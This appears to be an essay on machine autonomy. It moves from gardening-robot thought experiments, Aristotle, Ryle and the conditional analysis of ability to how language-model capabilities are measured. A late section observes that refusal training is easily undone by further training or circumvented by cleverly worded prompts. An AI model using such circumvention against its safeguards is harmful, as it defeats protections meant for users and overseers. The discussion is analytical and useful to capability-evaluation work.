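# Can a machine act autonomously on its own abilities?

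## What the question asks

Engineers and philosophers mean different things by "autonomous". Engineers call a vehicle, a weapon or a computer program autonomous when it works for a time with nobody steering it. Philosophers have mostly kept the word for persons, and before that for states, that govern themselves. Both uses matter here because a machine can have the power to do something, and do it, and one may still doubt that the action was its own. Perhaps the action belonged to whoever built the machine or switched it on.

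*Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) describes an imaginary gardening robot with wheels, arms and a moisture sensor. It goes around the gardens in an area, checks how dry the soil is, and carries water or turns on a tap where needed. Suppose three households each own one. The first robot waters the beds when its owner presses a button. The second starts without being asked whenever its sensor reads below a certain level. The third is charged and in working order, but it stays in the shed and never waters anything.

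All three robots have the same faculties, which are general powers such as perception, memory, reasoning or planning. Each robot can sense moisture, store a map and plan a route. They also have the same ability, which is the power to do a particular thing, in this case to water a garden. They differ in exercise, which is the use of an ability on an occasion. The robot in the shed has the ability but never exercises it.

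Action is harder to define. An action is something an agent does, not something that happens in it or to it. If the robot's tank leaks over the roses, they get watered, but the leak happened to the robot, which exercised no ability. When the owner presses the button and the robot drives out and waters, it does exercise an ability, but we still can't tell from the wet soil whether the robot did something or the owner merely set off a process in it. Calling the robot an agent doesn't help, because the standard definition of an agent, which Tollon uses in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, is a being able to act, so the label presupposes the answer. The robot next door looks like a better candidate because nobody told it to water on that particular morning, though somebody chose the moisture level that sends it out. The question is what a machine needs, beyond faculties and abilities, for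 its use of them to count as autonomous action, and whether any machine has it.

### The engineer's sense and the philosopher's

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean working without continuous outside control (operational autonomy). Philosophers use it to mean directing one's conduct by one's own reasons, values or ends (self-government).

Johnson and Verdicchio make the engineering idea more exact. Autonomy in their sense requires that a program's course of action takes shape while it is running, in response to the environment and without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers is not autonomous in this sense, even though it runs without help, because its author fixed every step in advance. They also compare two programs that buy shares in the best company available. When two companies tie, one program sends its user a message and waits for a choice. The other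 breaks the tie itself, perhaps by taking the company that comes first in the alphabet, taking the oldest one, or drawing a random number. The second program is more autonomous. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, uses a similar definition from Amitai and Oren Etzioni, in which a machine is autonomous if it can follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without real-time human input.

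The random draw makes the program independent of its user, but it provides no reason to buy one share rather than the other. A machine can therefore become more autonomous in the operational sense through a component that has nothing to do with reasons.

The word "autonomy" has an older use in politics. The legal philosopher Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, derives it from the Greek stems for "self" and "law", so to be autonomous is to have or make one's own laws. Its earliest recorded use in English, from 1623, concerns the right of a state or institution to run its own affairs, and Feinberg thinks it plausible that "personal autonomy" began as a political metaphor. Formosa also traces the idea from the self-governing cities of ancient Greece to Immanuel Kant, who tied autonomy to the freedom that reason gives persons to govern themselves without obedience to others.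 Later writers widened the idea to include living by one's own authentic desires as well as by a universal law of reason.

Feinberg distinguishes four meanings of "autonomy" as applied to a person. It can mean the capacity to govern oneself, which is a matter of degree, or the actual condition of self-government, along with the virtues that belong to it. Some people use it for an ideal of character modelled on that condition. It can also mean the right to govern oneself, a sovereign authority that Feinberg describes as absolute within one's own moral boundaries.

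The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) treats the capacity for autonomy as the basis of the other notions, and says that an agent who exercises it effectively is in the condition of autonomy. A prisoner whose guards decide when he eats, sleeps and walks may keep the capacity but fall far short of the condition. The capacity is the ability to govern oneself, and the condition requires exercising it. The question about machines concerns both. Whether a self-governing machine would be admirable, or would have a right to be left alone, is a separate question, and a machine might have the capacity without the right.

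One part of Feinberg's discussion of autonomy as a right applies to machines. He says that in politics, "autonomy" often means something weaker than sovereignty. A state can grant a region home rule while keeping its ultimate authority, and can withdraw the grant when it likes. The garden robot's independence is similar, because its owner gave it a task and can take the task back by switching it off. But a region under home rule still governs itself in the matters handed over to it, so the robot may have the capacity to govern itself even though it lacks sovereignty.

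### Why independence does not settle the matter

A machine's operational autonomy does not show whether it governs itself. Two garden robots could both run all summer without human input. One opens the tap whenever the moisture reading falls below a set level. The other, which nobody has built, waters because it wants the plants to live, stops when it learns of a drought, and would give up watering lawns altogether if it came to think them a waste of water. Asking only whether a person was controlling the robots would not distinguish them.

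Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency*, give the example of the refrigerator in Johnson's kitchen. It keeps its temperature "on its own", and in that respect one might describe it as an autonomous agent working for her. They distinguish this from moral autonomy. Humans think, choose and act for reasons, and a rule about what someone ought to do makes sense only for a being that can choose whether to follow it. They conclude that the capacity to operate independently is not enough to give a thing moral standing. Tollon gives the example of a military drone that flies alone to strike a location a person entered before take-off. The people there turn out to be civilians. The drone was autonomous in the engineer's sense, but nobody would hold it responsible for the deaths, because the error was human.

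Whether self-government requires independence is less clear. An agent whose every movement someone else controls can hardly be governing itself, whatever capacity for self-government it retains. So independence is worth testing for, because self-government probably requires it, though independence alone does not amount to self-government.

Some philosophers put machine autonomy and human autonomy on a single scale, which seems to threaten the distinction between them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start by contrasting a self-driving car with a remote-controlled one. They say the self-driving car has basic machine autonomy, which they place at the low end of a spectrum, with the full autonomy of some mature humans at the high end. In his earlier paper, Formosa supported this continuity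 by arguing that humans and machines alike become more autonomous when they take on significant choices and less so when they hand them to others. If that is right, a highly independent machine might seem to be partway to full autonomy.

But the requirements at the upper end of the spectrum are different in kind. There, Formosa and colleagues require an agent to set its own goals, have a real range of options and be able to revise the values that guide its choices. A car that learns to handle twice as many roads becomes more independent but comes no closer to being able to revise a value. It seems better to use two scales, since a machine can be high on one and low on the other. Misselhorn (2022) makes the same distinction in writing about the project of building moral capacities into machines. She says autonomy has a technical meaning in that project, and she sets aside the Kantian meaning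 of setting one's own ends.

In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) reports several philosophers' complaint that engineers confuse autonomy with automaticity. Both words contain the Greek for "self", but "autonomy" adds *nomos*, law, and "automaton", on her account, adds movement. An autonomous being prescribes the rules of its own conduct, while an automaton moves as someone else has programmed it to. Spiegel herself thinks the boundary is fluid, because learning algorithms work more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. That is good evidence that independence comes in degrees, but little evidence about whether prescribing rules to oneself does too.

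### Objections to the word

Some writers would rather not use one word for both senses, because the two are easily confused. Deborah Johnson objects most directly. According to Tollon, she thinks "true" autonomy should remain a term for human beings, since an artefact's behaviour can always be traced to the intentions of its designers and users. She also worries that the word misleads people who do not know how computers work. As she and Verdicchio describe it, these people hear that a machine has autonomy and imagine something with free will and its own interests that programming cannot control. This observation does not depend on Johnson and Verdicchio's 2017 conclusion that public fear of such machines was misdirected, which is a claim about how well designers can limit what their machines do and needs separate evidence.

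Tollon doubts that the word "autonomous" is useful in either its engineering or its moral sense. On the engineering sense, he draws on Richard Alterman, who questioned the distinction between people preparing a system and the system running. When a running system hits an error, its developers repair it and put it back into use, so its intelligence owes much to people and machine working together. Tollon infers that "autonomous" describes nothing at the level of design, though it may still suit the way people describe a system's behaviour. On the moral sense, he objects that Johnson's version brings in needless metaphysics. She bases it on a freedom that is not determined by prior causes, which is a contested position in the debate over free will, so anyone who adopts her version has to settle that debate before saying anything about machines.

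Thomas Christian Bächle objects to the dispute as a whole. In *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay for the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), he argues that setting human autonomy against machine autonomy is unproductive, because the two sides begin from different premises and reach predictable answers. Machines are not autonomous in the human sense, and it is doubtful whether humans are either. He prefers to treat autonomy as a relation. People depend on language, laws and their bodies to govern themselves, and no person or machine is wholly self-sufficient or wholly free of outside direction. Johnson's refrigerator fits this view, since it runs only if she pays the electricity bill and the power company's staff do their jobs.

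These are fair complaints about careless use, but we can still ask the question if we test the two senses separately. Even if Johnson is right that the moral word should be reserved for humans, we can ask whether a given machine acts on reasons and has ends of its own, and report the result in other terms. She and Noorman object mainly to moving from a helpful metaphor to a moral status when nobody knows how the imagined machine would work. We avoid that by finding out how a machine works.

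Tollon himself points to an answer to his metaphysical worry. He lists plainer accounts of autonomy, including acting in accordance with one's aims and acting free of coercion or manipulation, and none of these requires a choice without prior causes. Readers who think only an undetermined choice is free will find these accounts too weak, but they must then prove that humans make such choices, just as they demand proof for machines. To address Alterman's two stages, one can ask whether a machine is independent over a stated task and period. The developers' earlier preparation of the machine is a fact about its origin and needs a separate argument.

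If autonomy is a relation, as in Bächle's view, one can still ask whether a machine is autonomous, but one should say from whom it is independent and in what respect. A self-driving car and a remote-controlled car depend on the same roads, fuel supply and traffic law, but they plainly differ in who steers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* mentions a suggestion that goes further, that the word "autonomy" refers to different things in different contexts. Even then, one can ask the question about each of those things in turn.

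Judging any actual machine therefore requires first understanding why autonomy should be what links an ability to an action, and then establishing that the machine has the ability. The next questions are whether it works independently, whether it acts for reasons, whether its ends are its own, whether having a designer rules out autonomy, and whether autonomy requires a living body or recognition by others.

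## The argument that autonomy turns abilities into actions

An ability can go unused, and many abilities can serve opposite purposes. A locksmith can take the day off, or she can use her skill to let you into your house or to rob it. Her skill doesn't explain which of these she does. One can argue from cases like this that something besides the ability must turn it into action, and that this is autonomy.

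### Aristotle on heat and medicine

The oldest source for this line of thought is Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which separates powers that involve reasoning from powers that do not. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease. Medical knowledge includes an account of what health is, and because disease is the lack of health, a doctor who understands health also understands disease and knows how to produce either.

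A few chapters later Aristotle considers what happens when a power meets something it can work on. When a hot iron touches wax, the iron must heat the wax. A doctor's knowledge can't work that way. If it took effect automatically whenever she met a patient, it would make the patient well and ill at the same time, which is impossible. Something else must determine the outcome, and Aristotle says it is "desire or will". The doctor will produce whichever outcome she decisively desires, provided the patient is there and in a condition she can affect.

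*Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, a 2026 article in the journal *Philosophy*, cites a similar passage from Aristotle's book on the soul. He says there that people with medical knowledge do not always heal, and infers that something other than their knowledge controls whether they act on it.

He does not require the desire to be free of prior causes. On his view, an agent who has a rational power, desires to use it and is in the right circumstances must use it. The doctor's desire determines the outcome as strictly as contact does for the iron. So a machine does not belong in the same class as the iron merely because its behaviour follows strictly from its internal states.

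### The argument step by step

One can reconstruct the full argument in five steps, though no single author states it this way.

1. An agent can use the same faculties, and often the same ability, to do opposite things.
2. Having an ability therefore does not settle whether the agent uses it, or for what.
3. Something other than the ability must settle it.
4. If the agent settles it, the agent acts autonomously.
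5. So autonomy is what turns an ability into an action.

Steps 1 to 3 come from Aristotle, except that he names desire or will where step 3 has only "something". Step 4 draws on the modern idea of self-government that Feinberg and Formosa describe, and has no counterpart in Aristotle's two chapters.

The conclusion does not follow from steps 1 to 4. They allow that someone other than the agent settles whether an ability is used, as the owner of a garden robot does by pressing a button, and they leave open whether the robot's watering would then be an action. The argument needs the further premise that the use of an ability is an action only if the agent settles whether to use it. This premise is the hardest part of the argument to defend, but the earlier steps also need checking.

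### Whether opposite uses need a chooser

Philosophers disagree about what Aristotle's doctor shows. Some contemporary writers hold that agents differ from other things in having "two-way powers", each of which can be exercised in two opposed ways. For Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward, the two ways are acting and not acting. Kim Frost thinks they are two contrary actions, such as healing and harming. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* argues that Aristotle believed in neither kind of power. On this reading, medical knowledge only enables the doctor to understand health and disease, and that understanding does not move her to act. A desire to heal does, but she cannot cure anyone without knowing medicine. A cure therefore requires both, and she connects them by working out how to bring about the change she wants in this patient.

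This reading makes the argument easier to defend, because the argument then needs only two partial causes, one that supplies the know-how and one that starts the movement. The agent doesn't also need a special power to go either way. A garden robot with an excellent map of the soil might have something like the know-how but lack anything that would make it leave the shed.

Step 2 also holds under a different definition of "ability". Some philosophers define an ability as what would make an agent succeed if it tried, which leaves open whether the agent will try.

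But opposite effects do not show that a desire is at work. A reversible heat pump uses the same compressor to warm a room in winter and cool it in summer. A valve determines which it does, and nobody thinks the valve has desires. Step 3 is right that something besides the ability must determine the effect, but that could be a valve or a person's finger. Aristotle could fairly reply that the pump has no account of warmth from which to work out how to cool. But then the doctor's understanding matters more than her ability to produce opposite effects, so producing opposite effects is not enough to show that a machine is like the doctor.

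We must also distinguish opposite uses of an ability from mistakes. In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) describes a boy who knows how to tie a reef knot but carelessly ties a granny knot. The boy has failed to use his competence. He has not used a second competence in making mistakes, because there is no such thing. Likewise, a doctor who misreads a chart and harms her patient has failed to use her medical competence, and only a doctor who poisons deliberately uses it for the opposite purpose. So if a broken sensor leads a garden robot to flood the roses, the flood is not evidence that the robot could choose between watering and drowning them.

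### Ryle's regress

If the agent settles the matter by performing an act, such as deciding to use the ability, something must then settle whether the agent performs that act. Ryle raised this difficulty for the theory of "volitions", hidden mental acts of willing that supposedly set the muscles going. If a man cannot help willing to pull a trigger, Ryle says, it would be absurd to call his pulling it voluntary. If his willing is voluntary, then according to the theory it must come from an earlier act of willing, and that act from another, without end. One suggested reply is that "voluntary" and "involuntary" do not apply to volitions at all. Ryle answers that "virtuous" and "wicked" then presumably don't apply to them either, which would embarrass moralists who base their systems on volitions.

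Ordinary choices explain voluntary action no better than volitions do. People do weigh options and choose one, but choosing is itself something a person can do voluntarily, so on this theory it would have to result from a prior choice to choose. Ryle also points out that most voluntary actions do not follow any indecision, and that a person can resolve to go to the dentist and then not go.

An engineer would meet the same difficulty if she tried to make the garden robot autonomous by adding a decision module to start the watering program, because something has to start the module. If she adds a second module to do that, something has to start the second one too. If she connects the first module to the moisture sensor instead, the sensor triggers the watering, as it did before she added the module.

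The regress refutes the argument only if "the agent settles it" means that the agent performs a further act. Aristotle's version does not need one. A doctor normally wants her patient to recover without first deciding to want it, and Ryle himself observes that Aristotle discussed what motivates conduct at length without mentioning volitions. We can keep step 4 if we take it to mean that the use of the ability comes from the agent's own desires, values or reasons. We then have to explain what makes a desire the agent's own, but we no longer need an endless series of choices.

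Ryle's book also suggests why it may be a mistake to picture autonomy as a link. Ryle imagines a foreigner at his first cricket match who learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, rather than a separate job. Ryle does not apply the example to autonomy, but somebody who lists a robot's perception, memory and planning, then searches for the part that provides the autonomy, may be making the same mistake. Autonomy may be a way of using those faculties, in which case no separate component has to provide it.

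Ryle says that people could tell voluntary actions from involuntary ones long before anyone thought of volitions. To find out whether a boy is to blame for tying a granny knot instead of a reef knot, we check whether he knew how to tie a reef knot, for example because he had been taught, usually got it right, or could correct other people's knots. Then we check whether anyone forced him, and whether he was panicking or had numb fingers. We could examine a machine in much the same way, by establishing its ability and then looking for interference. A reliable garden robot that waters the plants undisturbed would pass. This would show that nothing prevented it from using its ability properly, but not whether it governed itself in using it.

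### Desires, instructions and opportunities

The added premise, that using an ability is an action only if the agent settles it, has to account for people who do what they are told. Suppose a manager tells a clerk to send a rejection letter to an applicant the clerk would have hired. The clerk looks up the address, corrects a spelling mistake and posts the letter. She has plainly acted, since sending the letter is something she did and not something that happened to her. But the manager settled what she would do, and she was not acting on her own judgement of the applicant.

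Someone might reply that the clerk did govern herself, because she could have refused and decided that keeping her job mattered more. This reply has some merit, since she may be following her own values when she obeys an order she disagrees with. But if deciding to go along with somebody else's plan is always enough for autonomy, then almost everything a person does on purpose is autonomous, and we learn very little from the claim that autonomy turns abilities into actions. If autonomy requires more than that, the clerk's letter is an action without autonomy.

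The clerk's case suggests a simpler account of how abilities turn into actions. A desire can prompt the use of an ability, as with Aristotle's doctor, and so can an instruction, but neither is the same as self-government. There must also be an opportunity, which is not self-government either. Aristotle makes opportunity part of the power itself, since a doctor's power to heal depends on there being a patient in a suitable state.

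However, an instruction can work in two different ways. The manager's order gives the clerk a reason, which she can weigh against other reasons and might reject. The button on the garden robot closes a circuit. Calling both of these "an instruction" hides the difference that makes us confident that the clerk acted and unsure whether the robot did. Some philosophers think that acting for reasons also makes an act autonomous, but the clerk has a reason for posting the letter whether or not they are right.

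In computer programs built on language models, people can finely divide control over the use of an ability. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) arranges such programs in levels by who controls what. At the lowest level, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the next level, the model picks which path the program follows, and above that it chooses which tool to use and what to put into it. A "multi-step agent" also determines whether to continue and what to do next, although people still decide which functions exist. At the highest level, the system writes and runs new code. In the sample code for this level, the system creates its code from a user's request, so it may control every step that follows even though a person's instruction prompted them all.

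Mitchell and colleagues quote a much older version of the same idea from Aristotle, who imagined that masters could do without slaves if their instruments worked by themselves, either on command or by "intelligent anticipation". Both kinds of instrument would do the master's work, but the kind that anticipates what he wants would need fewer orders.

We can therefore ask what triggered the use of an ability and whose purpose it served. The second question matters more in Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). Her example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. It can recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance and suggest that the patient call a helpline. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. According to Popa, the workings of the software alone can't explain that caution. We also need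 to know that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa allows that a system might set its own goals, but she thinks they would be sub-goals that serve the purpose its designers gave it.

### The strong thesis and the weak thesis

The claim that autonomy turns abilities into actions has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a thing without autonomy never acts and only operates, as a pump does. In the weak version, a thing can act without autonomy, but only its autonomous actions are its own.

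The clerk is a counterexample to the strong thesis as applied to single actions, since she acted in a matter someone else governed. A defender could revise the thesis to say that only a being with the general capacity for self-government can act at all. The clerk has that capacity even when following orders, and a garden robot presumably does not.

This version is harder to refute with human examples, but animals are a problem for it. A spider that repairs its web does something, and nobody supposes that it directs its life by values it could revise. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie observes that accounts of agency have usually started from human intentional action, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms. She therefore considers simpler behaviour separately and asks what minimal conditions it must meet to count as genuine agency. Popa defends one set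 of conditions, taken from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. A system must be distinct from its surroundings, do something in them by itself, and do so according to a goal or norm. An animal can meet these conditions even if it cannot represent its goals to itself. Defenders of the strong thesis can insist that the spider merely operates, but they need a reason that does not assume the thesis.

Many philosophers accept the causal theory of action. As Popa describes it, an agent performs an action only if a suitable internal state causes the result in a certain way. For example, a person acts if she takes coffee from the cupboard because she wants a cup and believes there is coffee there. One could argue that machines have no such states and therefore never act. Mitchell and colleagues note that current AI agents are not known to have beliefs and desires in the sense philosophers have discussed,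 and they question whether such systems have agency at all.

That is a serious doubt, but it is about missing mental states, not missing autonomy. The causal theory requires that a desire cause the action, but not that the agent chose the desire, approves of it or can revise it. The clerk meets this condition because she wants to keep her job and believes that posting the letter will help. If machines merely operate, rather than act, because they have no desires, the strong thesis still gives the wrong explanation.

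The weak thesis is better supported, though it depends on the ambiguous word "own". Posting the letter was the clerk's own action in the sense that she alone posted it, but not in the sense that she decided on it or chose its purpose, because her manager did both. The weak thesis concerns the second sense. Popa, for example, is willing to ascribe a kind of agency to the mental health program but denies that it is a moral agent, because people set its goals. If it fails a patient, she traces responsibility to the designers and programmers, and possibly to the medical professionals who thought it suitable for that patient.

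If the weak thesis is right, a machine that doesn't govern itself might still act. It would then be easier to show that a machine acts than to show that it acts autonomously, and the two claims would need different evidence.

### Malle and Scheutz on choice in robots

Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz, who study what would make a robot morally competent, set a lower standard for action than most of the philosophers above. They hold that a robot would have choice and intentional action if it could acquire information about the world and use it to guide its actions in line with its goals. This directly challenges the strong thesis, because it does not require the robot to have values it could revise or ends it chose for itself.

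In a 2016 article on moral competence in robots, Malle defends the claim partly by appeal to how ordinary people think. Some sceptics hold that reasoned choice requires a free will that prior causes do not determine. Malle replies that most people understand free will as the capacity to choose and to carry out an intention without much obstruction. He adds that a robot must be able to learn from blame and take it into account in its next choice, because otherwise blaming it would achieve nothing. Without this requirement, very simple devices such as thermostats would meet the condition. A thermostat acquires information about the temperature and uses it in line with a setting that we could describe as a goal, but it does not learn from blame.

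The obvious objection is that a robot whose programmers have made it incapable of selfishness has no choice about behaving well. The first of Malle's two replies is that nobody could program a robot to act morally in every possible future. It would have to learn new norms, so it could go wrong out of ignorance and do better next time. But Ryle's point about the boy and the knot counts against this reply, because an agent that goes wrong out of ignorance fails to do the right thing without choosing the wrong one. The possibility of error therefore does not show that the robot had a choice.

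Malle's other reply is stronger. He says that in a moral dilemma, where a robot cannot satisfy every relevant norm and people could justify more than one option, the robot will have made a decision whatever it does. This shows that a robot with fixed moral aims could face a question its aims do not answer. Whether it makes a choice then depends on how it answers. The share-buying program that breaks ties alphabetically also ends up with one option when its instructions leave two. If Malle's robot resolved a dilemma the same way, we would have little reason to say it made a choice. We would have more reason to say so if it compared what each norm protects, and if a change in the facts would have changed its answer.

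Malle also reports that people readily blame robots. In two experiments, a total of 316 participants read about a dilemma in which either a human or a robot could save four people by killing one. On a 100-point scale, they gave the human an average of 53.8 points of blame for killing the one person and 18.2 for doing nothing, and gave the robot 40.6 and 31.8. The participants evidently found it natural to judge a robot's decision. But the robot was imaginary, and their answers are evidence of how people assign blame, which may not match what a robot can do.

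The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged people's performance in an item-finding game. Robovie insisted that they had found only five items when they had found more than the seven they needed. Afterwards, 65% of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable at all. Although 71% of the players believed that Robovie was working entirely on its own, the experimenters were controlling it from out of sight, so it lacked even the engineer's kind of autonomy at the time.

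*Robot Morality* (2017), an essay in the journal *Ethics in Progress*, argues that Malle's wider account of moral competence treats function too simply and that its components are closely tied to our ordinary idea of a person, which raises the question of whether machines could count as persons. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give a robot the whole of moral competence, but it has less force against the narrower claim about choice, because we already say that many animals choose between things without calling them persons.

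The Gradient essay combines Malle and Scheutz's claim with a limited form of autonomy. It concerns future military robots that could decide for themselves whether to attack and when to stop. They would have internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and some capacity to revise them. But their autonomy would be confined to one domain, just as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, cannot play chess. A robot might learn to tell combatants from noncombatants but be unable to tell students from professors.

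If such a robot could revise its values within its domain, it would exceed Malle and Scheutz's condition, which requires only that it use information to guide its actions by its goals. That may be enough for action, but a robot could meet the condition while pursuing goals that other people chose for it and that it cannot question.

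## Establishing what the machine can do and how far it uses it

A machine can't act autonomously on an ability it does not have, so a judgement about any particular machine begins with what it can do. A single success or failure is not enough to establish this. If a flower bed is wet after a garden robot drives past, a valve may have stuck open at that moment, and a robot that can water may still sometimes leave a bed dry. Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to say what a person can do, and their best-known answer depends on what would happen if the person tried.

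### Succeeding if one tried

On the conditional analysis of ability, someone can do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities finds a similar idea in David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains is free to move if he chooses to move and to stay at rest if he chooses that. The analysis gets most everyday cases right. It implies, for example, that a tall man can reach the top shelf, since he would if he tried, and that a toddler can't.

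Austin (1956), in *Ifs and Cans*, gives a counterexample to the view that "I could have" means "I would have if I had tried". He misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He did try, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. He means that he could have holed it in exactly the conditions there were, not on smoother grass, and he adds that further experiments might bear him out. One objection is that something must have caused the miss and made him unable to hole the putt. Austin attributes this objection to a modern faith that everything has an explanation. He thinks the ordinary word "can" carries an older belief, that a human ability is liable to fail now and then for no reason.

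One can accept the example without the older belief. A common reply is to distinguish a general ability, such as sinking short putts, from a specific ability, which is being in a position to sink this one now. The golfer had the general ability but lacked the specific one at that moment. This reply saves the conditional analysis only as an account of specific abilities, and people who ask what a machine can do usually mean general abilities. A single failure or success proves little about a general ability. The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in his life and be unable to do it again.

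Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample is harder to deal with. He imagines being offered a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so if he chose to take one, he would. But he cannot bring himself to choose to, so he is unable to touch them. The conditional is therefore true even though he lacks the ability.

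Philosophers have tried to fix the analysis. Donald Davidson suggested replacing trying with desires and beliefs, so that a person can do something intentionally if she would do it given a desire and a belief that made it reasonable. This does not solve Lehrer's case, because his aversion prevents him from having the desire. Christopher Peacocke added that the person's trying must be a close possibility, not something we can rely on never happening. That deals with a permanent aversion, but not with a mood that comes and goes unpredictably. While the mood lasts, his trying is a close possibility, but he still can't touch the candy. A newer theory treats an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, but Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that it has some of the same problems.

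Perhaps "can" covers two questions. A physiotherapist who asks whether Lehrer can pick up a sugar ball wants to know about his hand, and the answer is yes. A host choosing sweets wants to know whether he will be able to eat them, and the answer is no. Both questions also apply to machines. Someone worried that thieves will copy a language model wants to know what they could get out of it by any means, while a school about to give the model to its pupils mostly wants to know what it will do when they use it.

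### What trying means for a language model

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning models, using the large language models behind chatbots as their main example. On their account, a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that a model is an agent.

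They developed the proposal because a simpler one attributes abilities too readily. On the simpler view, which they think most engineers hold, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. They imagine a man named Kevin who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be separating battered vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be battered. Either way, we should not trust him to judge a new vase.

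Models have done much the same. In 2019, researchers examined BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that a few rules of thumb explained most of its success, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. Its scores dropped on sentences designed to make those rules fail. In 2023, another group found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of causes and effects used to test causal reasoning.

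Harding and Sharadin therefore count a success only when the task itself is the best explanation of the output. They define a model as able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever it is directed at the task. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for choosing each next word from the model's scores.

One proposed way to find out whether an output is directed at a task is to change the input in two ways. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when she changes something that doesn't. For example, suppose a model gives 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but asking for "the sum of" the two numbers should not. If the prompt also told the model to output 57 whatever the question was, the answer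 would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when 23 became 24, showing that the output was not directed at addition. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57, but rewording the question would then probably change its answer.

An attempt need not succeed. A model whose answers were always one too high would give 58 for the first sum and 59 for the second, however the evaluator phrased the questions. By this test it is trying to add and failing. The evaluator can then discard every output that was not an attempt and calculate how often the model succeeds in the rest, repeating this under different background conditions to find those in which it succeeds most often. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the result if few attempts are left. If a model attempted only three sums in a thousand, getting all three right would be weak evidence that it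 can add.

The test has limits, most of which they acknowledge. It measures only behaviour, so it can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. In a task such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so there is almost nothing irrelevant to vary. They suggest that evaluators may sometimes have to examine a model's internals as well.

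A pocket calculator also seems to pass. Its answer changes with the digits but not with how slowly someone presses the keys. So "trying" in this sense requires no desire or effort, and is much less than Lehrer needed to reach into the bowl. It is enough for deciding whether an output is evidence of an ability, but it doesn't show that a model that tried to add wanted to.

### Models trained to refuse

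Many developers train their language models to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains a second model to predict which output they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. After this training, the language model writes hate speech far less often, so one could conclude that it has lost the ability to do so.

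Harding and Sharadin think that training a model not to produce hate speech usually doesn't remove its ability to do so. The model would still produce hate speech if it tried, but it tries less often. Their evidence is that this stage changes the model little compared with the training before it, and that the usual methods penalise large departures from the earlier model. A small amount of further training easily undoes the effect, and cleverly worded prompts can get around it without any further training. On their view, the model is like the robot in the shed, which has an ability it isn't using.

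A developer could instead leave the model alone and attach a separate filter to block harmful outputs before a user sees them. If the filter worked perfectly, the model would keep its general ability to write hate speech, but the model and filter together would not have it. Harding and Sharadin compare the filter to thick padding around a vase. A person who can break vases keeps that general ability even though she can't break this one while the padding is on. Whether "the machine" can write hate speech therefore depends on whether we mean the model or the whole product.

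Lehrer's problem would return if refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt got the model to try to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin want to say that such training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, and then their definition would wrongly count the model as having the ability. Their notion of trying is so thin that they are not sure this conditional has a truth value. In case it is true, they borrow a fix from work on human abilities, under which an agent can do something if some action is practically available to it and trying that action would typically result in its doing the thing.

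The repair explains some odd cases. If Lehrer could shut his eyes and grab a handful from the bowl, he would probably get a red sugar ball, so it seems fair to say he could take one after all. Similarly, a model might refuse a direct request for hate speech but write a hateful speech for the villain of a novel.

For a model that produces only text, Harding and Sharadin measure how available an action is by how likely the model is to produce an output that would count as performing it. An action that no output would perform is not available at all. These probabilities depend on the prompt, and nobody can try every prompt. If an evaluator fails to get any hate speech out of a model, she has some evidence that it has lost the ability. That evidence grows as she tries harder and uses more varied prompts, but she may still have missed one that works.

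### When the evaluator supplies the trying

Evaluators often put a few solved examples before the question they want answered. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the examples work partly by getting the model to try the intended task rather than some other one. On their view, asking the model to write out its reasoning step by step instead raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. A careful evaluator uses both techniques. If the model does something other than the task, she changes the prompt until it attempts the task, so that she doesn't mistake a misunderstanding for an inability.

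Prompting a model to attempt a task is the right way to establish whether it has an ability. But the result shows only what the model does when someone directs it to the task. It isn't evidence that the model would have taken up the task unprompted, or for reasons of its own, so the test leaves open whether the model can act autonomously.

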